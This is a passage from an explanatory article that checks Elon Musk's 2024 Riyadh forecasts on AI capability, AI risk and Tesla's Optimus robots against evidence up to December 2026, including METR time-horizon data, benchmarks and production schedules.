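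The FII Institute report also includes the prediction about wages, but without the condition, and it describes Sachs as taking a different approach from Musk. The condition shows where they disagreed. Sachs accepted for the sake of argument that AI would soon be as capable as Musk expected, and asked who would gain from it. Musk's answer in Riyadh was a "universal high income" for everyone. Sachs thought that technology had already enriched lucky people and strained declining communities, and that AI would speed this up. AGBI's quotation has a gap after the condition, so Sachs's exact reasoning is uncertain, but in either version he objects to Musk's good outcome as much as to the bad one.

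AGBI introduces Sachs among the speakers who warned about "what bad could look like", so a reader might conclude that Musk's 10 to 20 per cent was partly an estimate of the chance of severe inequality. Nothing Musk said supports that. He might count as good a future in which AI works exactly as its owners intended and makes goods very cheap, but leaves most people without a wage.

The same article quotes Dan Schulman of the investment firm Valor Capital Group, who thought AI might cause 15 to 20 per cent unemployment. This figure is close to Musk's but measures a share of workers rather than a probability. Schulman called it "a potential scenario", while AGBI opens the article by saying that critics regard the destruction of jobs as certain. Another investor, Antonio Gracias of Valor Equity Partners, used Musk's phrase and gave it a specific meaning. He said that if countries weaponised their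 AI models "and it goes bad", with the models taught to hurt humans, the result would be "a Terminator future".

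## How have his forecasts about AI and robots held up?

Musk's Riyadh estimate has no time limit, so nobody can yet judge it right or wrong. But he gave dates for most of his other forecasts about AI and robots in that talk, and several of those dates have passed.

| Forecast in October 2024 | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI gets "10 times better per year", or 10,000 times in four years | October 2028 | No unit, so nobody can check it directly |
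| AI can do anything a human can | October 2025 to October 2026 | Missed |
| AI matches all humans combined | 2028 or 2029 | Musk now expects it around 2031 |
| Limited production of Optimus | 2025 | Began in 2026 |
| Volume production of Optimus | 2026 | Musk now expects it in late 2027 |
| At least 10 billion humanoid robots, at $20,000 to $25,000 each | 2040 | Open |

### Ten times better per year

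Musk never said what he was counting when he forecast "ten times better", so the phrase means little. If a model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly one year and 99 the next, its errors have fallen tenfold, from ten to one, but its correct answers have risen by only a tenth.

One measure of AI progress that does have a unit, the length of the tasks models can complete, grew in 2026 at almost exactly the rate Musk gave. METR researchers Kwa, West and colleagues proposed it in March 2025, five months after the talk, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the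 abilities models need for AI research were improving rapidly. On METR's data, time horizons in 2026 were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

This doesn't prove Musk right. He named his rate before the measure existed. Before 2024, time horizons had grown only about threefold a year, and four years at that pace would give an 81-fold improvement instead of a 10,000-fold one. Musk may have foreseen the acceleration, but he gave no reasoning in Riyadh to show that his figure was more than a lucky guess.

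Most of the tasks also involve software, which suits AI unusually well. Developers improve models by rewarding them for correct answers, and this works best where a computer can check the answers. METR also tried tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A tenfold yearly gain on coding tasks is poor evidence of how fast AI is improving at work that needs judgement.

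The growth rate seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, which would leave growth somewhere between eightfold and thirteenfold a year. The horizons themselves were less reliable, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would bias the growth rate.

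It is less certain that the trend carries over to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of METR-style horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google, using tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect Musk's claim of tenfold yearly improvement, because both measures would still grow at the same rate. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, AI is improving at real research work by less than ten times a year, though four months of data from one company are not enough to settle the question.

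### Anything a human can do

In April 2024, six months before Riyadh, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year" (Morris 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). He had previously expected full artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the whole range of human abilities, only in 2029. His similar forecast in Riyadh, "possibly within the next year or two", still included the end of 2025 but extended to October 2026.

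The best evidence for his forecasts comes from mathematics. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed and that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. AI has also contributed to verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On problems like these, AI has gone well beyond what almost any person can do.

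But Musk forecast that AI would be able to do *anything* a human can, and a model that is brilliant at mathematics isn't necessarily competent at easier things. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions recent mathematical advances of this kind and then tests models on questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

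The exam has 544 questions, in groups of four close variants, and the researchers gave it to 18 models. The five best answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to be right across repeated tries and the variants of each question. Visual perception errors accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

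These scores make the models look less reliable than they are on everyday questions, because the researchers built each group around a question that at least one of five models had already failed at least once in four attempts. The best models could also solve every group when one success in four tries was enough, so they mostly lack consistency, not ability. An employer who needs mugs counted wants the right number every time, which a careful person can provide, though someone defending Musk could say that one success in four tries satisfies "able to do". Models also showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test from the same month with 2,876 questions on visual tasks that people find easy, such as reading text in images and tracking objects.

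Musk's forecasts have failed most clearly on physical work, and he has more or less admitted it. In his July 2026 interview with The Economist, three months before the later of his two deadlines, Zanny Minton Beddoes suggested that humanoid robots did not yet have the abilities that physical jobs such as assembly require. "Right," he answered. He had already called AI "somewhat confined to the digital realm". In October he was still listing basic problems with Tesla's own robot.

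Even for work at a computer, his claims in July fell a little short of the forecast. He said AI was better at writing software than at least 90 per cent of professional engineers. He began to say that AI could do everything a person does at a computer or on a phone, but seems to have corrected himself to say that it would be able to "very soon".

The forecast as he worded it was therefore wrong. He hedged with "possibly", but he chose the dates, and both have passed. A narrower forecast, that AI would outperform most experts at some demanding kinds of computer work by late 2026, would have been right and still bold in 2024.

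### All humans combined

In Riyadh, Musk expected AI to equal the combined abilities of all humans in 2028 or 2029, about three years after it could match any one person. In July 2026 he guessed that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in "around five years", or about 2031. His date had moved two or three years later in 21 months, so the milestone was slightly further away than when he spoke in Riyadh. If he still expects a three-year gap, he now expects AI to match any single person in about 2028.

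Not all his dates move later. In November 2025 he said that work would become optional in 10 to 20 years and that money would stop being relevant "if you go out long enough" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be*). Eight months later he told Minton Beddoes that money would not matter in 2036. These forecasts are hard to test. His forecast about the combined intelligence of all humans is also hard to test, because there is no agreed way to add up human intelligence.

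### Ten billion robots

At least 10 billion robots at $20,000 to $25,000 each would cost $200 trillion to $250 trillion, roughly two years of the world's economic output. Spread over 15 years, that is about $13 trillion to $17 trillion a year. The true cost would be higher because robots wear out and have to be replaced. Such spending is conceivable if each robot does enough work to pay for itself, so the forecast depends on what the robots can do as well as on how many factories can make.

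The required growth rate is just as demanding. Suppose, for illustration, that the world had 10,000 humanoid robots at the end of 2025. To reach 10 billion by the end of 2040, a millionfold increase, the number would have to multiply by about 2.5 every year for 15 years. Starting with ten times as many robots, 100,000, would lower that yearly multiple only to about 2.15.

New industries can grow that fast while they are small, but keeping it up is much harder. Starting from 10,000 robots, the world would have about 4 billion at the end of 2039 and would need to add another 6 billion in 2040, more than sixty times the number of motor vehicles it makes in a year.

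Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, agrees with Musk that work is heading towards full automation, but she doubts that costs will fall quickly enough to meet his timeline. She told Rogelberg that AI is getting cheaper while robots remain expensive and highly specialised. Engineers have been improving machines since the Industrial Revolution, she said, and progress in an old technology tends to get harder. Her argument from history is weaker if AI lets one machine learn many jobs, which earlier engineers could not achieve. Tesla is counting on this but has not yet shown that its robot can do it.

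Musk also has an interest in forecasting a high number of robots. He wants Optimus to make up 80 per cent of Tesla's value, according to Rogelberg. Investors who expect billions of robots have a reason to pay more for Tesla's shares.

### Optimus against its schedule

Tesla reported on 21 October 2026 that it had started producing Optimus at its factory in Fremont, California, where it used to build the Model S and Model X. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that the company said these were its first humanoid robots to reach the quality it requires for mass production. Musk had promised limited production in 2025, so it came late unless prototypes count.

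Tesla has installed most of a production line designed to make a million robots a year. Musk said it would take "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate, according to *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026). In early December, *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave his latest date for large-scale production, about a year after the volume production he had forecast for 2026. Tesla has disclosed the line's planned capacity but not how many robots it has made, and 易 notes that it has not disclosed any orders or sales revenue for them either.

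The remaining problems are basic. On the October earnings call, Musk said Tesla still had to improve the robot's AI, mechanical design and reliability, including making sure it doesn't wear out after a month, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*. An Optimus engineer said the hand was one of the hardest parts. Its fingers have to be soft enough to hold delicate objects and tough enough to survive constant use, and unlike human skin they can't heal.

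Training is difficult too. Tesla collects driving data from its customers' cars, but it has no comparable fleet of robots at work. It plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. Many of the first robots will therefore be used for training, though Tesla would presumably prefer to sell them. Musk expects to deliver the first ones to other companies around the end of 2027, for dangerous or repetitive industrial jobs. Until Tesla sells them, nobody can test his price of $20,000 to $25,000.

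If Tesla's announced factories ran at full capacity from the start of 2028 to the end of 2040, they would make only 143 million robots, or 1.4 per cent of 10 billion. The Fremont line would make 13 million of them. The other 130 million would come from a line Tesla is building in Texas, which it hopes will eventually make 10 million a year.

Other companies could make up some of the difference. Lambert thinks the Chinese carmaker XPeng and Hyundai's Boston Dynamics are at least as far along as Tesla, though Musk says nobody is close. Lambert adds that they face the same problems with hands, durability and AI, so more competitors would not remove the main obstacle. The forecast for 2040 has 14 years left and could still come true, but Tesla's progress so far gives little reason to expect it.

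### His defence of his record

Musk admitted in Riyadh, "I'm often optimistic on timing," then complained that the press reports when he is late but never when he is early. As examples of early projects, he cited Tesla's factories in Shanghai and Nevada and xAI's Colossus cluster. He said the Nevada factory took 18 months instead of the expected two years, according to New Atlas.

Musk has a point about the press, because a missed deadline makes a better story than a factory that opens early. A reader who knows only the headlines will think him less punctual than he is. But his own examples are just as selective. Morris lists several late projects, including self-driving cars, which Musk said for years were imminent, flights to Mars, which he first promised by 2024, and the Cybertruck, which arrived more than two years late. A fair test would need every dated forecast he has made, recorded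 before anyone knew the outcome.

His three examples are also of limited relevance because all are construction projects. Engineers already knew how to build what he wanted, and the question was how fast they could do it. A driverless car or a robot with working hands depends on solving a problem first, and nobody can know in advance how long that will take. His forecasts about AI and Optimus concern inventions of this kind, where his record is much worse than it is with buildings.

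These missed dates don't show whether the Riyadh figure is too high or too low. If AI reaches a given level in 2031 instead of 2028, the danger comes later, but it is smaller only if people use the extra years to make AI safer. Testing Musk's skill with probabilities would require many forecasts in which he gave a percentage, to see whether the things he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance happened about that often. In Riyadh he mostly said "probably" or "possibly" instead of giving a percentage.

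Musk's optimism about dates is not a good reason to adjust the figure in either direction, since he has never explained how he arrived at it. Someone who expects hard engineering to go smoothly may expect the same of AI safety, in which case 10 to 20 per cent is too low. But someone who overestimates how soon AI will become powerful may also overestimate how powerful it will get, and so how dangerous, which would make the figure too high.
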